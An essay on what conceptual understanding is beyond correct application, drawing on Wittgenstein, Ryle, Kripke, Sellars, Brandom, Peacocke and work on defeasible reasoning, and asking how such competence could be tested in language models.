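# Understanding and Correct Application: Testing Conceptual Competence in Language Models

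## What separates getting a claim right from understanding it?

A concept is what a general word such as "fragile" expresses, and people use concepts to classify things and reason about them. Conceptual competence is whatever abilities a thinker must have to count as understanding a concept. Philosophers disagree about what those abilities are. One candidate is correct application, which means saying correctly whether the concept fits a given case. Yet a pupil can do this and still seem to have missed something. This disagreement now has practical importance because computer programs answer questions about almost any concept, often correctly, and it is hard to tell what their correct answers show about their understanding.

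Mathematics shows the difference between being right and understanding clearly, because a program called a proof checker can establish correctness on its own. It verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts the proof, the theorem holds as stated, even if the person who submitted the proof understood none of it.

The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI tools now make it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or the area. People who produce papers this way probably could not explain their result, why they study the problem, or what to try next. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665. The committee therefore asked for a video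 of 20 to 30 minutes with every paper. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions* (2026), a listed author must appear on screen and explain the problem, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

So the committee distinguishes between a correct paper and the author's understanding of it. A video may not measure that understanding. One of the committee's fears is a speaker who cannot answer basic questions, and nobody can question a recording. An author could also memorize a script, which would leave the same doubt about the talk as about the paper.

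### The pupil and the vase

A teacher tells a pupil that the vase on the shelf is fragile. The pupil believes it and repeats the sentence whenever someone asks about the vase. By ordinary standards the pupil now knows that the claim is true, though a strict philosopher might say that a pupil who doesn't yet know what "fragile" means knows only that the sentence is true. But the pupil may not be able to say whether the teacup next to the vase is fragile too.

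With practice, a pupil learns to sort household objects faultlessly into fragile ones, such as a vase, a teacup and a wineglass, and ones that are not fragile, such as a saucepan, a cushion and a wooden spoon. The pupil may still draw no conclusions from this, and pack the teacup underneath the saucepan, or decide that the vase isn't fragile after all because it has stood on its shelf for ten years without breaking. The latter would be a serious mistake, because fragility is a disposition to break when struck, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has it, and a thing can have a disposition that it never shows. Gilbert Ryle made this point in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he noted that glass can be brittle and never shatter.

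Someone who packs the teacup on top, and who sees that ten years without incident prove nothing, is competent with the concept, or at least much closer to competence. Much of this competence is knowing what follows from a claim and what it rules out, which philosophers call its inferential role.

The competent person may still not know why the vase is fragile. A copper pot dents where a clay one shatters because metal deforms at the tip of a small crack and blunts it, while fired clay hardly deforms, so the crack keeps spreading. A pupil who heard only "because it is fired clay" would have a true reason but little insight. The philosopher Alison Hills, whose view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), has a similar moral example. A person can accept on someone's word that giving to charity is right because people owe assistance to the very needy, yet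 only vaguely understand how the two claims connect.

This pupil could acquire four things one at a time and stop at any point: knowing that the claim is true, sorting cases correctly, being competent with the concept, and understanding why the claim is true. Putting that competence into words seems to be a fifth. Ryle describes a boy who picks up chess by watching which moves other players allow, and plays properly without being able to state the rules. Another boy might recite the rules perfectly but be unable to make the moves, and nobody would say he knew how to play.

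### Understanding as an ability

Wittgenstein and Ryle both argued against the idea that understanding is a mental event behind all these performances that produces the right answers.

In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), one person writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another, who is watching, suddenly says that he can go on. Perhaps the formula n² + n − 1 occurred to him, or he noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or he only felt that this was easy. Wittgenstein argues that none of these is the understanding, since the formula could occur to someone who did not understand the series. The man's circumstances entitle him to say "Now I can go on", for instance that he has learned algebra and used such formulas before, and how he continues the series shows whether he was right.

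Wittgenstein also notes that people use "understand" in some ways like "can". It makes sense to ask when a pain got less, but it is odd to ask when someone stopped understanding a word, or whether a person knows how to play chess all the time or only during a move.

Ryle calls understanding a part of knowing how. Two boys give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, but one is working it out and the other says it by rote while thinking about cricket. They may sound exactly alike. For Ryle, the difference lies in what else each boy can do, not in a second, hidden performance inside the more attentive one. Similarly, a soldier may hit the bull's eye by luck or by skill. Ryle would find out which by watching the later shots, when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and by listening to the advice the soldier gives the man beside him. No single sign settles the question, but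 a modest number of different kinds of performance generally does.

Neither philosopher equates understanding with a list of right answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* argues that Ryle was not a behaviourist in the usual sense. He held that learning the meaning of an expression is learning to operate correctly with it, in a broad sense of "operate". Replacing a word in a statement with one that has a different meaning changes what the statement implies, what tests it needs and which statements it conflicts with.

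An obvious objection is that this confuses understanding with the evidence for it. A sleeping chess player still understands chess, so surely something about her now explains why she would play well if she woke up. Wittgenstein has an imagined opponent say nearly the same thing, that continuing a series only applies one's understanding, which is the source of the correct use. He answers that if the source is something like a formula, people can apply it in more than one way, so the application remains a criterion of understanding. That seems right about formulas and mental pictures, but it is less decisive against someone who thinks the source is a brain state. Wittgenstein's main reply to that view is that such a state calls for a second criterion, some knowledge of how the apparatus works apart from what it does. A neuroscientist might readily accept this and still hold that understanding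 is a brain state.

### Plus and quus

If understanding is an ability shown over many performances, how many are enough? Wittgenstein says that no one could state a limit, and he gives an example that raises a further problem. A pupil has learned to write number series on instruction and has done well at "+2" in exercises up to 1000. Told to continue, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil says that he went on in the same way. Hannah Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, discusses Wittgenstein's diagnosis that this pupil naturally understands the order as others would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000 ..." Everything he wrote in training fits that order and the teacher's equally well.

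Saul Kripke built a general argument out of this in 1982. Suppose that someone has so far only added numbers below 57, and now meets 68 + 57. The answer is surely 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant another function, quus, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives as follows:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

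If that is what the person meant, then the answer consistent with their past use is 5. The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but questions which function the person had in mind.

No past answer helps. There are 57 whole numbers from 0 to 56, which makes 57 × 57 = 3,249 sums, and an examiner could set every one of them without finding a difference between plus and quus. Setting 68 + 57 does expose quus, but the sceptic can then move the threshold, say to 100:

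| Sum | Plus | Quus | Quus with the threshold at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 10 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 56 + 56 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 | 125 |
| 99 + 99 | 198 | 5 | 198 |
| 100 + 1 | 101 | 5 | 5 |

Any rule that differs from the intended one only for numbers larger than those in the test will also pass the test. Asking for the rule in words does not settle which rule is being followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that Kripke's sceptic will give those words a deviant reading too.

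Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means by any word, a conclusion Kripke himself found intolerable. A weaker claim is enough for testing, namely that a finite run of correct answers does not by itself settle which rule the person is following. Not everyone thinks Wittgenstein was raising a problem at all. On John McDowell's reading, which Ginsborg sets out, someone who takes part in the practice of adding can know that another person is adding two. This looks impossible only to a philosopher who insists on starting from what a complete outsider would see. Ginsborg thinks going on with a series is more basic than applying a rule. On this view, the pupil who writes 1004 goes wrong simply because 1004 does not fit what he did before. Both replies seem strongest for a learner who responds to examples much as the teacher does.

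The sceptic admits that quus is a wild hypothesis, and more ordinary misunderstandings cause more trouble in classrooms. The pupil with the vase may have taken "fragile" to mean "made of glass or china", and would still have sorted the vase, teacup, wineglass, saucepan, cushion and spoon correctly. Asking the pupil to sort an eggshell would reveal the mistake. Varied trials chosen with the likely errors in mind, much as Ryle waits for the wind to change, cannot refute every possible rival hypothesis, but they can refute the ones a learner is at all likely to have.

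### Three readings of "correct application"

Whether understanding is more than correct application depends on what "correct application" covers. If it means being right about the cases someone has tested, understanding is plainly more, because someone following the quus rule or the glass-or-china rule would get those cases right, and so would the boy thinking about cricket.

Suppose instead that it means being right about all possible cases. No examiner could run that test, but it does exclude quus and the glass-or-china rule, which narrows the gap between being right and understanding without closing it. "Has three sides" and "has three angles" fit exactly the same polygons, so someone who sorts polygons perfectly might have either concept in mind. Philosophers also cite the chicken-sexer, who can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to give any grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia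 of Philosophy notes that it is much more plausible to say that such a person knows the sex of a chick than to say that someone understands the American Civil War but cannot explain any of it.

On the widest reading, correct application covers every correct use of a concept, including drawing the consequences of a claim, seeing what it excludes and giving it up when the reasons for it fail. Putting the teacup under the saucepan therefore counts as misapplying "fragile". A person who never made any such mistake would have about everything that Wittgenstein or Ryle could ask for. They might still lack an explanation of why the claim is true, or perhaps something about how they arrive at their answers. This reading makes it easy to agree that understanding is just correct application, but the agreement settles little, because nearly everything in dispute is now included in the meaning of "application".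 It also doesn't help an examiner choose which uses to test.

### Language models

A language model is a program trained to predict text by estimating how likely each possible continuation is. Developers then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and some models can run with or without these steps.

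The older puzzles apply to language models with little change. A model's training text includes definitions of "fragile" and many sentences about fragile vases, so a right answer may be rote, or it may come from an ability that would extend to an object nobody has written about. The steps that a reasoning model writes out add evidence, as the soldier's advice to his neighbour does, but they are further performances, and neither writing a correct formula nor having one in mind is the same as understanding.

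A teacher can test whether a child understands a word with a few well-chosen cases, because the teacher knows roughly what mistakes children make with it. A language model has learned the word very differently and may be following a rule that no child would think of, so the eggshell might be the wrong case to ask it about.

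## What is it to grasp a concept's inferential role?

An examiner who wants to know whether a pupil understands "fragile" can keep looking for an object that the pupil classifies wrongly, or can tell the pupil that something is fragile and ask what follows. Inferentialист philosophers think that understanding a concept consists in mastering the inferences that involve it, so for them, asking what follows tests understanding itself. Wilfrid Sellars argued for this view in the 1950s, and his follower Robert Brandom uses the example of a parrot to explain it in *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*.

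### The parrot

Suppose a trainer teaches a parrot to say "That's red" exactly when a human observer would call something red. The parrot and the observer then share a reliable disposition to respond differently to different things. Iron has one too, since it rusts in wet surroundings and not in dry ones. An observer of red things needs such a disposition, but if that were enough for having a concept, iron would have the concept of wetness.

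Sellars proposed that the parrot lacks understanding because it does not treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured", or as conflicting with "That's green". The parrot draws no conclusions from the noise it makes, although people can, as they do from a thermometer. This explanation is more definite than saying that the parrot lacks awareness. Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, finds that easy to say but uninformative, because "awareness" here is little more than another word for understanding.

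Sellars's account of observation therefore has two parts. An observer must respond reliably to what is in front of her, and her response must be a move in what he calls the game of giving and asking for reasons, which means a claim that can serve as a reason for other claims and for which someone could ask her reasons. She sees that the ball is red without inferring it, and Sellars grants at the outset of *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* that seeing that something is so differs from inferring it. But what she has said when she says "red" still depends on how that claim connects with others.

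Sellars's story of a tie seller called John shows that someone can be inclined to call a thing green without claiming that it is green. John can tell green ties from blue ones at a glance until his shop installs electric lights. Under the lights, he calls some ties green that turn out in daylight to be blue. He learns to say "It looks green" instead. He feels the same pull towards "green" as before, but he no longer claims that the tie is green, so he isn't committed to what would follow if it were. The parrot may feel a similar pull, but it can't withhold a claim as John does, because it doesn't make claims.

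If Sellars is right, nobody can have just one concept, and no language could consist only of reports of what people see. An animal without language would also have no concepts, however well it tells food from poison. Many people find that last consequence too strong, but they can still accept that sorting things reliably is not enough to have a concept.

An example with a human makes this point more forcefully, because it avoids doubts about the minds of birds. Brandom imagines a device that lights up in front of all and only the things that have a property called "gleeb". Its owner could classify every possible object correctly, yet would have no idea what he was saying about an object when he called it gleeb. So applying a concept correctly in every possible case is not enough for understanding it. If the owner later noticed what else gleeb things have in common, he would be learning what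 follows from a thing's being gleeb, which is what the inferentialist thinks he was missing.

### Inferences that depend on content

In the *Begriffsschrift* (1879), Gottlob Frege compares "The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" with "The Persians were defeated by the Greeks at Plataea". The sentences differ slightly in sense, but whatever follows from the first together with other claims also follows from the second together with the same claims. Frege called what they share their conceptual content. Brandom draws from this the general criterion that two claims have the same conceptual content if and only if swapping one for the other never turns a good inference into a bad one.

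Frege treated truth as more basic than inference from the 1890s on, and John McDowell argues in *Motivating inferentialism* that even the early Frege was no inferentialist in Brandom's sense. If McDowell is right, inferentialists can't cite Frege as a predecessor and have to rely on their arguments.

One of these arguments concerns which inferences count. "It is scarlet, so it is red" is a good inference because of the concepts in it. Its logical form doesn't make it good, since "It is green, so it is red" has the same form and is bad. Sellars called inferences that are good because of their concepts material inferences. Brandom's other examples are inferring that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh because Pittsburgh is west of Princeton, and expecting thunder after seeing lightning. Many material inferences hold only as long as nothing unusual turns up.

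The traditional view is that these are abbreviated arguments. The speaker has left out a premise, such as "Whatever is scarlet is red", that would make the argument valid by its form alone. Sellars called this a dogma. A child who accepts the inference about Pittsburgh and rejects similar but bad inferences shows a grasp of "west" and "east", and Brandom asks what anyone gains by also crediting the child with an unspoken premise and an unspoken mastery of logic. The traditional view also threatens a regress, which Lewis Carroll made famous. If a thinker needs an extra premise to get from "scarlet" to "red", she might equally need another one to get from those two premises to the conclusion, and so on, until she makes an inference without adding a premise.

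Formal validity can also be defined in terms of material goodness, but not vice versa. An inference is good because of its logical form if it is good and stays good however its non-logical words are replaced. "The ball is red and round, so the ball is red" meets this condition, but the inference from "scarlet" to "red" does not.

### Circumstances and consequences

The logician Gerhard Gentzen defined logical words by two sorts of rule, which state when one may introduce the word and what one may conclude from it. For "and", written &, they are:

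- Introduction: from p and q, infer p & q.
- Elimination: from p & q, infer p; from p & q, infer q.

Michael Dummett extended this pattern to words in general. A speaker has to learn both the circumstances in which it is right to apply a word and the consequences of applying it. Brandom adds that the speaker endorses the step from the circumstances to the consequences just by using the word.

People can know when a concept applies without knowing what follows from applying it, and vice versa. Dummett describes a badly taught student who learns to classify arguments as valid or invalid much as one might classify poems as sonnets or non-sonnets. The student may classify every argument correctly without ever realizing that a valid argument gives anyone who accepts its premises grounds for accepting its conclusion. Conversely, someone may know that a soldier who is AWOL is liable to arrest but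 have no idea what a soldier has to do to be AWOL.

Dummett uses "Boche", an abusive term for Germans, as an example of a word whose conditions of application don't justify its consequences. The condition for applying it is that a person is German, and the consequence is that the person is barbarous and more prone to cruelty than other Europeans. A bigot who applies it to all Germans and nobody else classifies people correctly by that condition, but the inference from nationality to cruelty is wrong. Brandom observes that this fault is hard to correct while still using the word. To say that there are no Boche is to say that there are no Germans, and to say that there are Boche but they aren't cruel is to take back what one has just said. One can only decline to use the word. A person who declines for this reason seems to understand the word very well, which is a problem for the view that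 understanding a word is being willing to make its inferences.

Logic has its own example of a bad fit. Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", which has the introduction rule of "or" and the elimination rule of "and":

- From p, infer p tonk q.
- From p tonk q, infer q.

The rules for "tonk" allow one to go from "The ball is red" to "The ball is red tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from there to "The moon is made of cheese". Nuel Belnap's remedy was to admit a new logical word only if it creates no new inferences between sentences that do not contain it. Dummett saw "Boche" as failing a similar requirement. Brandom replies that the requirement is too strict outside logic, because useful scientific concepts also fail it. The concept of temperature, for example, let scientists draw inferences they could not draw before. The problem with "Boche" is that its inference is a bad one,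 which people discover by learning about Germans, not by inspecting the rules for the word.

### The role of "red"

Brandom, in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, describes inferential roles in terms of commitments, which a speaker must accept if she makes a claim, and entitlements, which are claims she has the right to make. If all the yachts in the harbour are sloops, someone who says that the yacht John B. is in the harbour is committed to its being a sloop, whether she knows it or not. A red sky at sunset entitles someone to say that tomorrow will be fine but doesn't commit them to it, because a falling barometer may suggest otherwise. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. A person can promise to work in the office all day tomorrow and also to drive a friend to the airport in the afternoon, but then she isn't entitled to claim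 that she will do either.

Part of the role of "The ball is red" then looks like this, if each colour word describes the whole ball:

| It follows from | It leads to | It rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The ball is scarlet | The ball is coloured | The ball is green |
| The ball is crimson | The ball is not a prime number | The ball is colourless |

What a claim entails is connected to what it rules out. "The ball is red" rules out everything that "The ball is coloured" rules out, such as the ball's being colourless. It also rules out "The ball is green", which "The ball is coloured" does not. Brandom uses this pattern to define one kind of entailment. Being a mammal entails being a vertebrate because everything incompatible with being a vertebrate, such as being a squid, is also incompatible with being a mammal. So someone who knew everything that each claim rules out could work out these entailments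 from that alone.

The table is also incomplete, and adding entries would not fix this, because what follows from a claim depends on what else a person has accepted. Simonelli (2023) points out in *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist* that someone who accepts that the ball is red and that the cube is pink is committed to the ball being darker than the cube.

### Keeping score

Brandom handles this dependence by comparing conversation to a game in which each player keeps score of what all the players are committed and entitled to. When Anna tells Ben, "The ball is red," Ben adds to her commitments that the ball is red, that it is coloured, and whatever else he thinks the claim commits her to. Next he adds what he thinks it entitles her to say, perhaps that the ball will be easy to find on the lawn. Finally he removes her entitlement to anything that conflicts with her commitments. If she said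 a minute ago that the ball was green, and hasn't withdrawn it, she is now committed to both claims but entitled to neither.

Ben's own score also changes. Unless he has reason to doubt Anna, he may now repeat her claim and refer anyone who challenges him to her, because she has taken on the job of defending it.

On this account, Ben's understanding of what Anna said consists in how he thinks it changes everyone's commitments and entitlements. The content of her sentence is, roughly, a function from any score before she speaks to the score afterwards. This idea of understanding is demanding, but it is quite close to what people ordinarily expect of a listener. If Ben agreed that the ball was red and then kept looking for a green one, Anna would doubt that he had understood her.

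Ben can understand a concept without knowing how to resolve every conflict. A microbiologist infers from a patient's symptoms that a bacterium is E. coli, which is Gram-negative, but a stain then turns the sample purple, indicating that it is Gram-positive. Anyone who understands these terms can see that she is not entitled to both conclusions. Whether she should doubt the stain or the description of the symptoms is a question for microbiology, and Brandom does not count the answer as part of the meaning of her words.

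The parrot's defenders can fairly object that a trainer could teach it to say "That's coloured" after "That's red" and to shriek at "That's green", yet these extra responses hardly seem to amount to understanding. Brandom would have to reply that Anna does more than produce one sentence after another, because she is answerable for what she says. Whether a machine could be answerable in this sense is disputed separately.

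### Which inferences are required?

Nobody draws all the consequences of a claim, so an inferentialist has to say how many a person must draw to understand it. Brandom treats understanding as a matter of degree, and says that a metallurgist understands the concept of tellurium better than he does. He also doesn't sharply separate knowing a word's meaning from knowing facts about the world. Yet someone who doesn't infer that the John B. is a sloop from its being a yacht in the harbour may understand "yacht" perfectly and know nothing about the harbour. The inference from lightning to thunder is less clear, because someone who has never heard of thunder may lack part of the concept of lightning or only some knowledge of meteorology.

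Christopher Peacocke tried to be more exact in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, explains that Peacocke identifies each concept by its possession condition, a statement of what a thinker must do to have it. To have the concept of conjunction, a thinker must find Gentzen's three inferences for "and" primitively compelling because of their form. "Primitively" means that the inferences compel her for some reason other than her having derived them from something else, and that she doesn't need to treat their correctness as depending on anything else.

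Peacocke assigns "and" whatever contribution to a sentence's truth makes these inferences preserve truth, so the inferences also fix that contribution. The introduction rule requires p & q to be true when p and q are both true, and the elimination rules require it to be false whenever p or q is false. Together they cover every combination and give the usual truth table. No contribution makes the rules for "tonk" preserve truth. They require p tonk q to be true whenever p is true and false whenever q is false, so it would have to be both true and false when p is true and q is false.

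Peacocke's condition for "red" concerns perception. The thinker must be disposed, in suitable circumstances, to judge that a thing she sees is red. Peacocke may use the word "red" to say what she is looking at, but he cannot describe her as already having thoughts about redness, because this would assume the ability he wants to explain.

This approach would give an examiner a short list of inferences to check, if philosophers could agree on the list. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* objects that there is no good way to separate the inferences that make up a concept from those that rest on factual beliefs, and the case of lightning makes that objection hard to dismiss. Ludwig worries instead that a thinker apparently has to recognize an inference's form to find it compelling because of that form, which already takes concepts. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain what it is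 to have a concept in simpler terms, but it matters less to an examiner, who only wants to know whether a pupil has the concept.

*Truly Understood*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes Peacocke's later work as giving truth and reference a deeper role in explaining understanding. Someone who holds this view may say that the inferences for "and" are good because of what "and" means, while an inferentialist says that "and" has its meaning because of the inferences. Both can agree that people who understand "and" make these inferences, so a test of inference could be useful whichever view is right.

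### Vases and teacups

Gareth Evans proposed a different requirement, the generality constraint. If a thinker can think that a is F, and can think about another object b of a suitable kind, then she must be able to think that b is F. *The Generality of Particular Thought* states the constraint for properties as well as objects, so that someone who can think that a vase is fragile must also be able to think that it has other properties within some reasonable range, such as being heavy or blue. The paper argues that Evans's version is too strong but that a weaker one is defensible.

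Peacocke derives the constraint from his account of concepts, and Ludwig points out that the derivation needs only a small part of that account. The concept "fragile" helps determine when thoughts that contain it are true. To have the concept is therefore to know what it is for an arbitrary object to be fragile. So anyone who has the concept and can think about the teacup knows what it would be for the teacup to be fragile.

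Evans's constraint helps us assess the pupil who repeats that the vase is fragile but cannot say whether the teacup is. If the pupil understands the question and merely doesn't know the answer, this doesn't violate the constraint. But if the pupil doesn't understand the question, they probably learned "the vase is fragile" only as a whole phrase. The constraint doesn't specify which conclusions the pupil must draw, so it can supplement a list of inferences but cannot replace one.

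### Do seeing and doing belong to the role?

The table for "red" connects sentences only with other sentences. Someone could learn it by heart and still be unable to pick out a red ball. Inferentialists disagree about whether such a person has missed part of the concept, and Simonelli sets out three positions that Brandom distinguished:

- **Weak inferentialism:** a concept must have inferential connections, but there may be more to it. Nearly everyone accepts this.
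- **Strong inferentialism:** inferential connections are all there is to a concept, in a broad sense of "inferential" that covers moves from seeing a red ball to saying "The ball is red", and moves from a decision to an action.
- **Hyper-inferentialism:** connections between sentences are enough.

Brandom calls himself a strong inferentialist, and most commentators agree. Simonelli argues that Brandom's theory is actually hyper-inferentialist, and better for it, because strong inferentialism is circular. Its rule for perception is that anyone who sees a red ball is entitled to say "The ball is red". But the inferentialist aims to explain what "red" means, and this rule already uses "red" to specify which balls it applies to. Simonelli would instead account for perception through inferences between sentences, such as the inference from "The ball is in front of Anna", "The ball is red" and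 "The lighting is good" to "Anna sees that the ball is red".

The charge of circularity is a good objection to explaining the meaning of "red" from scratch, but it has less force against an account of what a person must be able to do to have the concept. Peacocke uses "red" to describe what a thinker responds to, and an examiner who already knows what "red" means can put a red ball on the table to test for that response. Hyper-inferentialism also faces an old doubt, which Simonelli quotes from Timothy Williamson, that inferences between sentences could never explain how words refer to things outside language. Brandom thinks that the most abstract parts of mathematics may need no connection to perception or action, but that reliable responses are as essential as inferences for empirical concepts.

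An examiner may have to treat "prime number" and "red" differently. A language model that handles only text could meet every hyper-inferentialist requirement for both. For "red", a strong inferentialist would also want the model to tell red things from green ones, which an examiner can test if the model accepts images.

### What a test should look for

Suppose a pupil thinks that "fragile" means "made of glass or china". Asking the pupil to sort objects into fragile and not fragile will expose the mistake only if the examiner thinks to include a fragile object made of something else, such as an eggshell. An inferentialist can instead tell the pupil that a sealed box contains something fragile, and ask what follows. The pupil will say that there is glass or china in the box, and may not mention that the box shouldn't be dropped. This test can work even if the examiner doesn't know what the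 mistake is, which makes it attractive for language models, whose mistakes are hard to guess.

Such a test needs bad inferences as well as good ones, because otherwise someone who accepted every inference would get full marks. It should also vary the order of the claims and which claims appear together. Someone who has accepted that a ball is green and is then told that it is red ought to notice the conflict, but should not lose marks for doubting the new claim instead of the old one. Where an inference depends on a fact about the world, the test should supply that fact, so that someone who knows what a yacht is does not lose marks for knowing too little about the harbour.

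Sellars and Brandom regard mastery of inferences as know-how. A person can treat "It is scarlet, so it is red" as a good inference without ever stating that whatever is scarlet is red. Testers should therefore mainly observe people using inferences, for example by asking them which of two boxes to put at the bottom of the pile. Since grasp comes in degrees, a record of which inferences someone makes will be more informative than a pass-or-fail result.

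None of this answers Kripke's sceptic, since a pupil could make every inference on a finite list and still follow a deviant rule beyond it. A more practical worry is that a language model has learned the inferences by rote. Its training text has surely joined "red" to "coloured" many times, so the inference from "red" to "not a prime number", which few people have written down, is probably better evidence. Even a model that made all the right inferences might only be keeping score in the inferential game without taking part. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) distinguishes taking part in that game from contributing to communication, and an inferentialist who thinks that understanding requires taking part would also want to know whether the model can hold commitments of its own.

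## What is it to know when a claim no longer applies?

A red sky at sunset is a reason to expect fine weather tomorrow, but a falling barometer can remove that reason. Most everyday inferences are like this, and Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives examples involving much steadier things than the weather. Someone concludes that a wall is grey because it looks grey, although it may be a white wall in dim light. She expects her keys to fall when she lets go, although a tornado could carry them off. To find out whether two clock towers agree, she looks at one and then the other, assuming that the first clock hasn't jumped an hour in the meantime. Her premises support these conclusions without guaranteeing them. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, and information that removes the support a defeater.

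Adding conditions, such as that the light is good or that there is no tornado, can't rule out every exception to these inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* points out that a complete list would have to include exceptions that people haven't met yet and may not be able to imagine. Adding "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus*) doesn't complete the list either. In *Logic and the Structure of Reasons*, Brandom (2025) takes speakers who use this phrase to be admitting that there are defeaters they haven't named, and he says the phrase can't make a defeasible reason indefeasible. A person therefore has to recognize many exceptions as they turn up, and Brandom counts this ability as part of understanding a claim.

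### Rebutting and undercutting

Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater. Suppose someone has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Then she goes to Australia and sees a black one. This is a rebutting defeater, which means it gives her a reason to deny her conclusion. She can still believe that every swan she saw earlier was white. If her argument had been deductive, she couldn't rationally give up the conclusion and keep all the premises.

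Now suppose she has never been to Australia, but an ornithologist called Herbert tells her that not all swans are white. Simon, whom she trusts, then tells her that Herbert is incompetent. She can no longer rely on Herbert's word, but Simon has given her no reason to think Herbert is wrong about swans, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater, because it removes a reason's support for a conclusion without supporting the opposite conclusion. Similarly, someone who learns that a red light is shining on a red-looking wall should stop relying on how it looks, but concluding that the wall isn't red would confuse the two kinds of defeater, because red walls look red in red light too.

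Simon's remark also restores her original belief. To work out what she should believe, Pollock starts with an argument that nothing attacks, here the one that rests on Simon's word. That argument stands, so the one that rests on Herbert's word falls. Nothing left standing attacks the argument from the white swans, so it stands again. This procedure can't start when two equally strong arguments attack each other. If Jones comes into a windowless room and says it is raining, and Smith, who is just as reliable, comes in and says it isn't, Pollock thinks the people in the room should believe neither.

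Scott Sturgeon argues that undercutting defeaters work only together with a belief about what the threatened belief is based on. On his view, Simon's remark might make no difference to someone who had forgotten she got her opinion from Herbert. Casullo (2016), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this and defends Pollock. If Sturgeon is right, only a thinker that keeps track of its reasons can respond properly to undercutting defeaters, which would make them a harder test than rebutting ones.

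### Tweety

Logicians have a precise way to describe the difference between deductive and defeasible reasoning. Write G |~ A for "from the premises G one may infer A". Deductive logic obeys a principle called monotony, which rules out losing a conclusion by gaining a premise:

- **Monotony:** if G |~ A, then G, B |~ A, whatever B is.

A consequence relation is non-monotonic if it breaks this principle, so that for some G, A and B, one may infer A from G but not from G and B together. The standard example is a bird called Tweety, to which Schaefer (2016), in *Brandom's Account of Reasoning*, adds a jetpack:

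- Tweety is a bird |~ Tweety can fly
- Tweety is a bird, Tweety is a penguin |~ Tweety cannot fly
- Tweety is a bird, Tweety is a penguin, Tweety has a jetpack |~ Tweety can fly

The second line defeats the conclusion of the first, and the third reinstates it. Nobody has taken back a premise, since Tweety is a bird throughout.

The specificity principle explains why "penguin" overrides "bird". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) states it as a preference for the inference with the more specific starting point, and "penguin" is more specific because every penguin is a bird but not every bird is a penguin. The principle is less helpful with the jetpack. It would favour a generalization about penguins with jetpacks over one about penguins, but hardly anyone has learned such a generalization, so people work out the third line from what they know about jetpacks.

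Giving up monotony doesn't make every conclusion fragile. Many logicians keep a weaker principle, cautious monotony, on which it is safe to add a premise that one could already have inferred:

- **Cautious monotony:** if G |~ A and G |~ B, then G, B |~ A.

If "Tweety is a bird" supports both "Tweety has wings" and "Tweety can fly", someone who learns that Tweety has wings should still think that Tweety can fly. This principle is called cautious monotony. A person who gave up her conclusions whenever she learned something new would be no more competent than one who never gave them up. Brandom doubts that even cautious monotony always holds, because physicists who observe something their theory had only predicted may change their minds about its other predictions.

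### Striking a match

Brandom's own example has one more reversal than Tweety. It concerns a dry, well-made match, and each row of this table keeps everything in the rows above it:

| Added premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Someone strikes the match | It will light |
| The match is in a very strong electromagnetic field | It will not light |
| The match is in a Faraday cage, which keeps such fields out | It will light |
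| The room contains no oxygen | It will not light |

A physicist might question the second row, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Whether the field is a defeater depends on whether there is a cage, and whether the cage helps depends on whether there is oxygen. So nobody can rule out all the defeaters in advance, not only because there are too many of them but also because what counts as one depends on what else is true.

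A material inference is one that is good because of the concepts in it. Brandom concludes that each such inference has a range of premises that can be added while it stays good. *Roles and Reasons* (2025) gives the example of a hungry lion near a gazelle. The lion's hunger is a reason to expect an attack, but not if an elephant has just squashed the gazelle. Neither the position of a beetle on a distant tree nor the fact that it is Tuesday makes a difference. In Brandom's view, a person can grasp the concept of a lion without sorting all such additions correctly, but must have some sense of which ones matter.

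Leaving out a refinement that also lets one add conclusions, the definition is:

range of the inference from G to A = every set of premises W such that G, W |~ A

For the inference from striking the match to its lighting, the range includes {it is Tuesday} and {field, cage}, but not {field} or {field, cage, no oxygen}. The range consists of combinations of facts, so sorting single facts into harmless and harmful ones isn't enough. Bad inferences have ranges too. "The match is in a Faraday cage, so it will light" is a bad inference, but it becomes good if someone also strikes the match.

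Ulf Hlobil and Brandom build a theory of meaning on these ranges in their book *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons*. Two sentences have the same meaning in their sense if exchanging one for the other never changes the range of any inference. This is stricter than requiring that they lead to the same conclusions as things stand. "The vase is fragile" and "The vase will break if someone drops it" both support holding on to the vase, but different information would defeat the two inferences.

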